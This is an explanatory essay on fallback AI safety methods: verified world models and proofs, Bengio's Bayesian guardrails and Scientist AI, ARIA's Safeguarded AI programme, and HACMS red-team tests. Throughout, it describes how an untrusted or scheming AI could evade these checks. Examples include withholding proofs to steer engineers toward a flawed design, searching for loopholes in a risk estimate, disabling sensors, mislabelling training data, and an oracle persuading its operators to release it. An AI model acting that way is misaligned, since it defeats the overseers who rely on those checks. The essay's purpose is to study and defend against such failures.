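**Tests against data** can reveal errors in a world model. In the example of the two transmission lines, engineers could look for days on which both lines failed. At the true rate of one day in 2,000, ten years of records would have an 84% chance of containing at least one such day. Under the AI's model, that chance is only 0.4%, so a single double failure would be strong evidence against the model. But if the lines failed together only in a once-in-a-century storm, there would be about a 90% chance that ten years of records contained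 no double failure.

The engineers can do better by rejecting any assumption that the data don't support. However the two lines' failures are related, the lines can't both fail more often than either one fails, so the chance of a double failure is at most one in 1,000. The AI's trick doesn't work on a world model that uses this bound. But the bound is too high to meet a limit of one in a million, so the city would have to build a third line or find good evidence about storms.

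All four defences together might well be adequate for a power grid, which engineers understand and have measured for decades. They would give much less protection for an AI system that designs new organisms, because few people could audit the model and there would be hardly any data on the relevant dangers.

### What work an untrusted AI can still do

Whether people can safely delegate a task depends on what they can confirm for themselves afterwards.

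| Task | What people can confirm | Suitable for an untrusted AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding proofs | Every proof it submits | Yes, with several checkers |
| Writing controllers and other programs | That they meet the specification in the world model | Yes, if both of those are sound |
| Looking for gaps and errors | Every problem it reports | Yes, but a clean report means little |
| Drafting specifications | What reviewers can read and understand | Only short drafts |
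| Building world models | Agreement with data and established science | Only where data are plentiful |
| Deciding whether the evidence is good enough | Very little | No |

An untrusted prover can still influence the outcome by withholding proofs. Suppose engineers ask it to verify ten controller designs, one of which exploits an error in the world model. It could steer them toward that design by proving it safe and pretending that the other nine are too hard to verify. The proof it submits would be valid. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the same designs to several provers, including weaker ones, and by being suspicious when a simple design comes back without a proof.

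An older model that people consider safe could help draft specifications and world models, while the more capable, untrusted model only searches for proofs. This looks feasible because models already available in 2026 could do a great deal of formal work. It is unclear whether they could build a good model of a national grid, and people would still have to check the result.

How much the fallback depends on trustworthy AI therefore varies with the reason alignment research stalls. If it stalls because the most capable models may be scheming, developers can still use those models to find proofs, which is probably the largest part of the labour. If it stalls because people can't agree on how to judge conceptual arguments, they would have the same disagreement about a broad specification of harm. The fallback would then be limited to tasks such as controlling a generator, where people can write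 the specification themselves and test the world model against the machine.

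## Bounding harm with Bayesian predictions instead of proofs

Formal proof is of little use for tasks that nobody can fully model, such as judging whether a long conversation will hurt someone. Yoshua Bengio's variant of guaranteed safe AI is meant for such tasks. It replaces the proof with a trained system that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and the gatekeeper blocks the action if the estimate is too high. People would have to trust this system, so Bengio wants it to make predictions without having any goals.

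### Predicting and pursuing goals

Suppose a government asks an AI system how likely a struggling bank is to fail this month. If the system publishes a forecast of 30%, customers stay calm and the chance is 30%. If it publishes 99%, they withdraw their money and the bank almost certainly fails. A system with the goal of making its forecasts come true would do better to publish 99%, but a system that only predicts has no such goal. It can still predict how people will lie or scheme, as a detective can predict a thief's next move without wanting to steal.

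Isolating an AI system and letting it only answer questions doesn't make it a pure predictor. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that such a system, called an oracle, can still affect the world through its answers and might persuade its operators to release it. The paper assumes that the oracle has the goal of escaping and proposes ways to use it safely, such as restricting it to a short list of safe answers. Bengio hopes to train a system that never has that goal.

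Developers mostly train their models as assistants. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build an alternative. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people teaches it to choose answers for their effects, which leads to flattery and can lead to unintended goals.

### The most harmful plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the member who is right may be outvoted. If the committee always follows whoever predicts the most harm, it will never underestimate the risk, but one eccentric member can block everything. The paper proposes looking for a theory that predicts a lot of harm and is plausible given the data.

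Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes heating a reactor by another 10 degrees. The operators accept an explosion risk of up to 1%. Three theories fit the plant's records, though not equally well.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of an explosion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reaction speeds up steadily | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| The catalyst starts to break down | 0.08 | 0.5% | 0.0004 |
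| The reaction runs out of control | 0.02 | 30% | 0.0060 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, 0.73%, so a guardrail that uses the average approves the change. The cautious guardrail picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's chance of an explosion. Here that is the third theory, which gives a risk of 30%, so the guardrail blocks the change. Multiplying by the probability keeps out far-fetched theories, because a theory with a probability of one in a million would have a product of at most 0.000001, even if it predicted that an explosion was certain.

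If the operators fully trust the probabilities in the table, 0.73% is the right estimate and blocking the change is overcautious. But only one theory is true, and if it is the one in which the reaction runs out of control, the plant faces a 30% risk, however improbable that theory seemed beforehand.

### What the bounds assume

The simplest result in the paper is for independent observations from an unchanging source, such as tests on randomly chosen batches. It assumes that:

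- someone could list the theories one by one, even if the list never ends;
- no two theories make identical predictions;
- the true theory is on the list, with a starting probability above zero.

As data accumulate, the probability of the true theory then approaches 1. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of probability and predicted harm, so once the true theory is the most probable, the cautious theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one. But the paper gives no general formula for how much data this takes, so operators can't tell when the bound starts to hold.

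An AI system that acts breaks the independence assumption, because its choices affect what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which doesn't need independence. Suppose the true theory starts with probability p. For any small number δ, there is a chance of at least 1 − δ that its probability never falls below δp. The reasoning is the same as for the danger score of the overheating power line. One divided by the true theory's probability starts at 1/p and doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δp) is at most

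(1/p) ÷ (1/(δp)) = δ

The guardrail can therefore drop very improbable theories with little risk of dropping the true one. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and chooses a cut-off α. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δp, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ the highest chance of harm that any kept theory predicts

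for every action at every time. If the three reactor theories started out equally likely, the choice of α has these effects:

| α | Theories kept | Bound on the risk | Decision | Probability that the bound always holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | All three | 30% | Block | At least about 97% |
| 0.05 | The two most probable | 0.5% | Approve | At least about 85% |
| 0.1 | The most probable | 0.1% | Approve | At least about 70% |

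The figures in the last column cover the system's whole lifetime, so they don't get worse with each decision. But the risks of the approved actions still add up, as they did for the power grid.

The paper also proves a weaker bound that is easier to compute, because the guardrail doesn't have to work out which theories to keep. This bound is the largest product divided by δp. For the reactor, with δ = 0.05 and p = 1/3, it is 0.006 ÷ (0.05 × 1/3), or 36%. With many theories, p is small and the bound can easily exceed 100%, which makes it useless.

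### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list determines which features pay, and a lever's average payout is the number of paying features it has. The AI agent knows the levers' features but not the hidden list, which could be any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists. Individual payouts vary randomly around the average.

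The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at roughly the average payout of the best lever. The agent prefers levers it expects to pay well, so its goal conflicts with safety. It gets up to 25 pulls, and before each pull a guardrail forbids every lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a threshold. If the guardrail forbids all ten levers, the game ends.

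Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on the settings:

- A guardrail that knew the hidden list almost entirely prevented explosions at strict thresholds. At a threshold of 10%, explosions were common. This isn't surprising, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of at least one explosion.
- A guardrail that used the average risk prevented all explosions at strict thresholds, but often failed at looser ones. It generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the list.
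- The cautious guardrail with α near 0 forbade almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1 it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
- The guardrail that picked the theory with the largest product was also very conservative.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious bound works better than the average. With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and the guardrail was already extremely conservative when α was near 0.

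For larger α, the cautious estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theory guaranteed, but most of the overestimates were for safer levers. When a lever had a true 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. An operator who checked only how often the bound held overall would miss this.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) sets out a broader plan for a predictor called Scientist AI. It could speed up scientific research, act as a guardrail for AI agents, and help people build smarter AI more safely, a task the paper describes as particularly dangerous to give to agents. This last use matters most after a stall, because a predictor without goals would have no reason to sabotage alignment research.

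*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Software first labels the training data to separate facts from claims. For example, an old advertisement saying that cigarettes soothe the throat becomes the statement "a tobacco company claimed in 1950 that cigarettes soothe the throat". The predictor then has to explain why the company made this claim, and the company's wish to sell cigarettes explains it better than any medical benefit. A language model trained to continue the original advertisement learns to write like the company instead.

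A second component, the explainer, generates unobserved facts that could explain the data, such as what the company knew about cancer. The predictor assigns probabilities to these facts, and training pushes those probabilities towards the Bayesian probabilities given the data.

Ordinary software around the predictor controls which answers and actions are released. For each one, it queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the software releases it and if the software withholds it. If releasing it would raise that probability too much, the software withholds it. This assumes that doing nothing is safe, so a system that controls a moving car would need a backup.

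The guardrail in the 2026 paper uses the predictor's overall estimate, which averages over theories, rather than the estimate from the most harmful plausible theory. For the reactor, the overall estimate would be 0.73%. Operators who want to block the change would need a stricter limit or an extra safety margin. The paper allows for margins but doesn't derive them from the cautious bound.

### What LawZero has done so far

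Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models. He said the guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

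LawZero published a theoretical safety case for the predictor in July 2026. It proposes experiments and specifies what the labelling software must do, but it doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero has also found that existing language models can recognise two kinds of random disturbance to their internal activity. Developers use one of these, dropout, during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained.

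Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA to help train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. The safety case therefore still depends on assumptions that researchers need to test on a working predictor.

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported in January 2026 that Bengio had felt desperate three years earlier but was now convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals. He isn't relying on this technical solution, though, and in a later interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems.

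### When the true theory is missing

The 2024 bounds hold only if the guardrail's candidate theories include the true one. The paper shows how they can fail, using a fair coin and a predictor whose only candidates are two biased coins. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time under the first theory and 40% under the second. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 flips, heads can easily lead tails by ten, which moves even odds to about 58 to 1. A later run of tails can reverse them. The predictor never converges on either theory, and it often assigns nearly all its probability to a false one.

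The reactor theories could have a similar gap. If an impurity would make the reactor explode at the higher temperature, and none of the theories includes impurities, even the most cautious guardrail may allow the change.

The 2026 paper tries to avoid such gaps by considering every causal model that can be written as a computer program, giving shorter programs a higher starting probability. This includes all known scientific models. But combining so many theories with the 2024 bound would require extreme caution. Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write and therefore starts with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. The cut-off α has to be even smaller. If a false theory had the same starting probability as the leading one, the guardrail could not discard it until after about 1,000 observations that were each twice as likely under the leading theory.

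For some theories, those observations may never come. Two theories can make the same predictions about everything people have tried but different predictions about the proposed action. Nobody can safely try the action to find out which theory is right, so the guardrail may block a harmless action indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour, but they list excess caution as an open problem.

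### Approximate predictions and ambiguous harm

The predictor is a neural network, so its probabilities are only approximate. The 2026 paper argues that with enough computation, the network will rarely be confident when the exact calculation would not be, at least on the questions the system normally receives. An untrusted agent could search for the exceptions, as a planner could search for errors in a world model. The 2024 paper raises the question of how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate, and the 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks.

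The Bayesian approach handles vague definitions of harm better than a proof does. Developers can describe the harm in ordinary language, and the predictor can estimate its probability under several interpretations. Suppose a proposed message has a 0.1% chance of harming the reader if "harm" means physical injury, but 5% if it includes severe distress. A cautious guardrail can use the 5% figure even if no one has settled the definition.

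A guardrail can also treat tampering with the evidence as a kind of harm. As long as the sensors work, the data fit the theory that the system learns about actual harm and the theory that it learns only about harm the sensors record equally well. A cautious guardrail would keep both theories, so it could block an action that disables the sensors, provided one of them counts tampering as harmful.

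People still have to choose which harms to prevent. Bengio and colleagues admit that writing a definition of harm that withstands a system trying to get around it would arguably solve alignment. They argue that the definition needn't be perfect, because the predictor doesn't try to optimise it. This is true of the predictor, but an untrusted agent behind the guardrail may well look for harms that the definition leaves out.

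### Whether training can produce a predictor without goals

Bengio mainly argues that goals come from training that rewards a system for the consequences of its outputs. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers must not use the results of its answers to reward it, or even to choose between versions of it.

The paper expresses this independence from consequences as a symmetry. If the past gives no reason to expect one future over another, swapping the two must not affect the training. Suppose a marker moves left or right at random, and published forecasts influence its direction. A predictor with this symmetry can't steer the marker towards a point on the right from every position, because it would have to steer it equally towards the matching point on the left. It could still steer the marker back to the middle, which the authors acknowledge the symmetry doesn't prevent.

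One objection is that a predictor trained to be accurate might try to make the world easier to predict, as in the example of the bank. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward this, because the current training run never includes the results of the predictor's forecasts. When a forecast of either 30% or 99% would prove accurate, separate software chooses between them by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

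Another objection is that a network could develop goals by accident. The paper's central theorem addresses this with the bound

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

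The theorem follows easily from these definitions, but the bound is useful only if R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires its guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The authors call the figures illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

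Mistakes with a common cause could be far more likely, as with safety methods that fail together. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 wrongly learns that flattery is harmless. If that leads it to misjudge all 10,000 messages, about one predictor in 1,000 would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error should conflict with other evidence and raise the training error. That may often be true, but it needs testing, and they propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

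A third objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The explainer helps because it has to produce its reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor checks each one. But the authors accept that some knowledge may stay hidden in the network, and that in principle a goal could too.

### Is this easier to establish than alignment?

An auditor can read the training code to check whether developers ever rewarded the predictor for the consequences of its answers. A predictor that recognises tests can't fake this evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the predictor behaves in them. The predictor also needs only accurate beliefs, not good values.

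But the network could still have a goal that nobody rewarded. To rule this out, people would need evidence about the network itself, and the paper says that its symmetry is hard to confirm from behaviour. Developers would therefore face some of the same difficulties as with alignment, although the training gives them better reasons to expect success.

Developers also can't simply convert an ordinary language model into the predictor, because the safety case requires one trained only on labelled data. If the guardrail has to be as smart as the agent it monitors, they would have to train a second system of similar ability from scratch. They would also have to label an enormous amount of text correctly, probably with help from AI. An untrusted AI doing the labelling could mark false claims as facts, and the authors acknowledge that their design doesn't rule out attacks on this step.

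Critics also doubt that a purely predictive system could compete with agents that run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues answer that readable software could take the actions and consult the predictor about each one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is working on such extensions, but the safety case doesn't cover them. After a stall, the agent would probably be the untrusted model itself. An honest predictor could block many of the agent's harmful actions, but the agent would try to find ones that the predictor misjudges.

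## What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme attempted and why it changed course

Safeguarded AI is the largest practical trial of these ideas so far. The £59 million programme is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to keep powerful AI models in a secure facility and use them to produce narrower AI systems, each with a mathematical guarantee for one job. Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA gave up much of that plan, and the programme now concentrates on proving that important software is secure.

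### Three objections to refute

Dalrymple's first thesis divided the work into three parts and set each against a common objection.

| Part | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world | Software in which experts who aren't mathematicians can write world models and specifications, with a built-in proof checker |
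| Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets such a specification would cost too much to compete | A trained controller that, in simulation, has proven limits on risk and still outperforms controllers without them |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems, because companies would adopt ordinary AI | An organisation that runs one in real operations |

The toolkit had to connect models from different fields. For example, a lockdown during an epidemic changes electricity demand, so epidemiologists' models should fit together with grid engineers' models.

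ARIA planned a single grant of £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning part. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Dalrymple was worried about misuse, because a method for training AI to provably meet any specification would work just as well for a harmful one.

The applications part aimed for an AI system that would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field. Full use of the system had to be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included power grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand and can measure, and where small errors in the starting conditions don't ruin the predictions. He also wanted each problem to come in several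 sizes, from almost trivial to larger than anyone can handle today, so that progress would be easy to measure.

These criteria make sense for a first demonstration, but they exclude cases like Dickson's new virus. Even complete success on a power grid would not have shown whether anyone can model such cases.

### What the teams produced

Most of the programme's early output is theory. ARIA funded 22 theory projects that were together to produce one dissertation-length document defining languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. By August 2026, ARIA listed seven as closed and 15 as active. One published result, partly funded by ARIA, is Capucci and Myers' rule for combining separate proofs.

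Other teams are turning the theory into software. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA* offered £14.2 million for this work in early 2025. The timetable that year called for the theorists to deliver their language definitions in September 2026 and the programmers to finish about a year later, so the complete toolkit is still a plan. ARIA also funded six teams to study social questions, such as how to combine people's preferences about safety and how to verify an AI system without exposing private information.

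University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that the applications part of the programme had nine research teams across the UK. One team, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains. Its members interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and chose the most promising uses for guaranteed AI. They are now building and testing tools with industrial partners. The interviews are useful groundwork because modellers can easily leave out what only practitioners know. But ARIA's summary of the project gives no figures for safety or savings.

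ARIA planned to choose two to four fields in July 2026 and have real products or pilots running in them by the end of 2027. It cancelled that phase but allowed existing projects to run to their scheduled end, so the full demonstration on a power grid or a comparable system never got beyond planning.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part

On 28 November 2025, ARIA announced that it would not fund the £18 million organisation, even though it had paid a few teams to prepare full proposals.

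Dalrymple's main reason was the speed of AI progress. In an interview that ARIA published that day, he said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same trend. He now expected ordinary models to acquire many of the skills that the organisation was supposed to develop. He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop at once.

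Dalrymple was right about one of those skills, searching for proofs. Within a year, AI systems were verifying software that people use every day. He was much less clearly right about another skill on the original list, training neural networks that a verifier can handle. Commercial developers have little reason to work on this, and the largest network in the 2026 verification competition was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. ARIA also dropped its planned test of whether a provably safe controller can compete with an ordinary one, so the programme is unlikely to settle that question.

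ARIA gave a different reason for cancelling the second phase of the applications part. It had wanted to show developers a safer way to sell the benefits of a dangerous model, by keeping the model locked away and releasing only products that it had made and that had been checked. This made sense only if developers might hold back such models. According to ARIA, the pace of frontier AI has since proved that assumption wrong. Once anyone can use a dangerous model through a chat window, a gatekeeper at one company doesn't prevent people from doing harm with the models they already have.

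### The May 2026 thesis

Dalrymple became a technical adviser in 2026, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, became director. In her revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first thesis depended on such agreement, in the hope that rival developers would all accept the same restrictions. Ammann instead aims for resilience, making society better able to withstand dangerous AI whether or not anyone agrees to restrict it. The £18 million went into the toolkit.

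Ammann wants to design the toolkit for large numbers of AI agents instead of a few human specialists. Agents may have to supply a valid proof before adding a statement to the planned database, so that other agents can build on a stored theorem without rechecking it. Many agents could explore different proofs in parallel on their own copies, and the database would keep their dead ends and successes. The toolkit would also include software that looks for edge cases that the people auditing the specifications may have missed.

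The thesis doesn't settle how much the programme can rely on AI. Nobody has to trust the agents blindly, but Ammann accepts that how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". This matters for a fallback because, if models stop being steerable before the toolkit is ready, people will have to finish it with older models they still trust.

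ARIA has since funded the new plan, opening a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects in May 2026. It later awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In December, ARIA was still accepting applications.

ARIA's call for proposals expects teams of two to four people, each spending up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle. They spend six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent red team, which plays the part of attackers, then tries to break it for a week, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The first cycle was due to start on 1 September 2026, so it is too early to judge the projects.

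### Verified firewalls

Dalrymple's leading example of what the toolkit could produce was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attackers. A firewall at the edge of such a system filters incoming messages. Its proof might show that no message gets through without valid credentials, whatever an attacker sends.

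ARIA's call gives a related example in more detail, based on WireGuard, a widely used protocol for private, encrypted connections. A network that uses WireGuard also needs software to tell each device which other devices it may contact. Engineers would prove that only authorised devices can find and reach one another, and that this remains true when a device joins, changes its key or loses its permission. The proof would show, for example, that if someone steals a laptop and the company revokes its access, the thief can't use the laptop's old settings to reach the payroll server. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company gave access to the right people.

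The world model can be small, as in other proofs about software. If a proof shows that the software behaves only as intended, attackers have no coding error to exploit.

However, attackers have other ways in. ARIA estimates in its call that only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks of this kind. The rest involves phishing, other kinds of deception or compromised suppliers. Proofs about code also don't cover an administrator who sets the wrong policy, or a spy who works out a secret key by measuring a chip's power use.

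### HACMS and its red team

The best evidence that verified software withstands real attacks comes from HACMS, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its methods and results. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

At the start, professional attackers had six weeks to examine several vehicles, with full access to the source code and documentation. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. For example, they could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

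The researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the new software had no memory errors, which hackers often exploit, and that it ignored any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The attackers tried for another six weeks and found no way to break in remotely.

A later experiment is more relevant to untrusted AI. The researchers used seL4, the verified operating system core, to divide the quadcopter's main computer into two compartments. One held the security-critical code, and the other ran an unverified camera program. They gave the attackers complete control of the camera compartment. The attackers destroyed the camera program in mid-flight, but they couldn't escape from their compartment or disturb the flight. The same design also withstood attack on a Boeing helicopter large enough for two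 people, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

An untrusted AI could be much like those attackers, able to run anything on its own side of a barrier but unable to cross it. In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides other commands to keep an aircraft inside a set area, much like a gatekeeper with a very simple specification. Neither a dishonest maintenance worker nor a camera with hidden malware could make the helicopter leave its zone.

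Fisher and colleagues limited the tests to attackers without physical access and assumed the hardware was correct. Six weeks of failed attempts by human experts are also weak evidence of what a superhuman AI might find.

Proofs also don't catch errors in their assumptions. In 2011, John Regehr, who studies programming languages, reported 325 bugs in compilers for the C language. A few were in CompCert, which has a formal proof of correctness, but they were in a part the proof didn't cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. About six years of computing time found no errors in its verified middle stages of the kind that the same tests had found in every other compiler. Because verification worked very well where it applied, an attacker would do best to target the unverified parts or the proof's assumptions.

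A barrier also does nothing about outputs that its designers permit, such as messages that deceive people.

### Tamper-evident hardware

HACMS did not address physical attacks, but Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed hardware, which would block unproven programs, would have to withstand them. Its owner could try to open the machine and disable the check, so the machine has to make tampering evident.

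One way to do this is to give the chip a secret key for signing messages, along with sensors that erase the key if anyone cuts into the casing. An inspector could then ask for a signed statement that the chip has run only approved programs, and a chip that can't sign would fail the inspection. Devices that erase their keys this way already exist, but a chip that checks safety proofs for large AI models is still a proposal.

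This hardware could help with a problem Ammann raises in her thesis. Someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in use. Otherwise, a company could show regulators a proof about one model and run another.

The arrangement still depends on the sensors detecting every kind of intrusion, a physical claim that engineers have to test. A developer could also avoid the check by using older chips.

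| Guarantee | Threat it reduces | Threats it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Verified firewall | Attackers who exploit coding errors to get into a network | Phishing, stolen credentials, wrong settings and compromised suppliers |
| Verified compartments | A compromised program, or an untrusted AI, taking over the rest of the computer | Harm through permitted outputs, and faults in the hardware |
| Tamper-evident hardware | Owners who secretly remove a safety check | Chips without the check, undetected intrusions and bad specifications |

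### A retreat or a faster route

The change of course can fairly be called a retreat. Dalrymple set out to limit what a powerful AI system does in the world, whereas most of the new projects would protect computers from AI that people can already use. The original plan was hard because it required people to model the weather and millions of customers, agree on an acceptable chance of a blackout, and persuade a grid operator that a guarantee is worth its price. A proof about a firewall requires none of this, so even a perfect firewall would be little evidence about whether those problems can be solved.

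The change may still be a faster way to build tools that a fallback would need. A team can attack, repair and reverify a piece of software within weeks, while a grid operator would probably want years of evidence before handing over control. ARIA also plans to open-source the toolkit, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their models with it, because a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests. A gatekeeper also needs secure software, because an untrusted AI that can break into the computer running the verifier doesn't need to find a valid proof.

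Progress on software since the change supports this view. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because experts first have to work out what it is supposed to do. That advice now looks dated, because Google DeepMind's AI agents have verified Signal's existing encryption code. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports more than three million lines of proof, well below the total Tom's Hardware gave.

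According to Tom's Hardware, the agents first had to define formally how the processor's instructions, its memory and the operating system's processes behave. These definitions amount to a small world model. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes another project, in which a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Neither project needed the organisation that ARIA had planned to fund.

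But electricity customers, unlike processors and file formats, don't have written rules. Under Ammann's thesis, the programme would still move on to energy, transport and supply chains as the tools mature, and might open another call for applications in 2027. Since the programme ends that year, a serious demonstration on a power grid would almost certainly need new money. For anyone preparing a fallback, ARIA's change of course means faster progress on proof tools, which were already improving quickly, and a delay in practical tests of world models and safety specifications, which were furthest behind.

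## When to start, and what should trigger a switch

A fallback helps only if it is ready before anyone uses a model dangerous enough to need it. The delay to ARIA's practical tests therefore matters more if little time is left.

### Warning time and building time

Let W be the warning time, from a stall to the first use of a dangerously capable model. Let B be the time it takes to finish the fallback after the stall. The fallback is ready in time only if

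B ≤ W

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fallback for running a country's power grid takes six years to build from scratch, and that the stall comes three years before the first dangerous model. A team that starts at the stall finishes three years too late. If four years of the work is already done by then, the team finishes a year early. If the stall came at the end of 2029, the dangerous model would arrive at the end of 2032, so a team starting from scratch would have to begin by the end of 2026.

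Pausing the development of more capable models lengthens W, as long as work on the fallback continues. AI labour shortens B, but only for the tasks that AI can speed up. Suppose building the fallback would take six years without AI. Three of those years go into programs and proofs, which AI completes ten times faster. The other three go into measuring the grid, agreeing on acceptable risks and winning over its operators, which AI can't speed up. The total falls to 3.3 years, and even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below three.

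| Case | Building time | Warning time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6 years | 3 years | 3 years late |
| Prepared | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year to spare |
| From scratch, two-year pause | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year late |
| From scratch, faster AI labour | 3.3 years | 3 years | About 4 months late |
| From scratch, faster AI labour that also halves the warning | 3.3 years | 1.5 years | Almost 2 years late |
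| Prepared, faster AI labour that also halves the warning | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | About 5 months to spare |

Faster AI labour may not help an unprepared team at all, because the same labour speeds up the development of dangerous models.

Nobody will know the warning time in advance. If it is equally likely to be one, three or five years, then without help from AI the prepared team succeeds in two of the three cases and the unprepared team in none. Preparation should start with the work that AI can't speed up, such as collecting years of data on rare faults.

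### The pace of automated research

OpenAI's figures suggest that there may be less than three years of warning. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's November report on its own researchers, estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

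The agents are also working many more hours than in June, when they worked fewer than OpenAI's human researchers. By the company's September report, they were working 3.1 hours for every hour of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

These figures don't show that AI research is nearly automatic. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The results also depend on which tasks people choose to delegate. A Russian account of the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. One researcher felt more skilled than the agents at picking promising ideas but was not at all sure this would last.

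OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads forecasting work at the non-profit AI Futures Project, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. A six-year project that began today would not finish until the end of 2032. Full automation would probably shorten the time before both a stall and a dangerous model, though it is not the same as either.

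### Guarantees first, alongside other work, or after a stall

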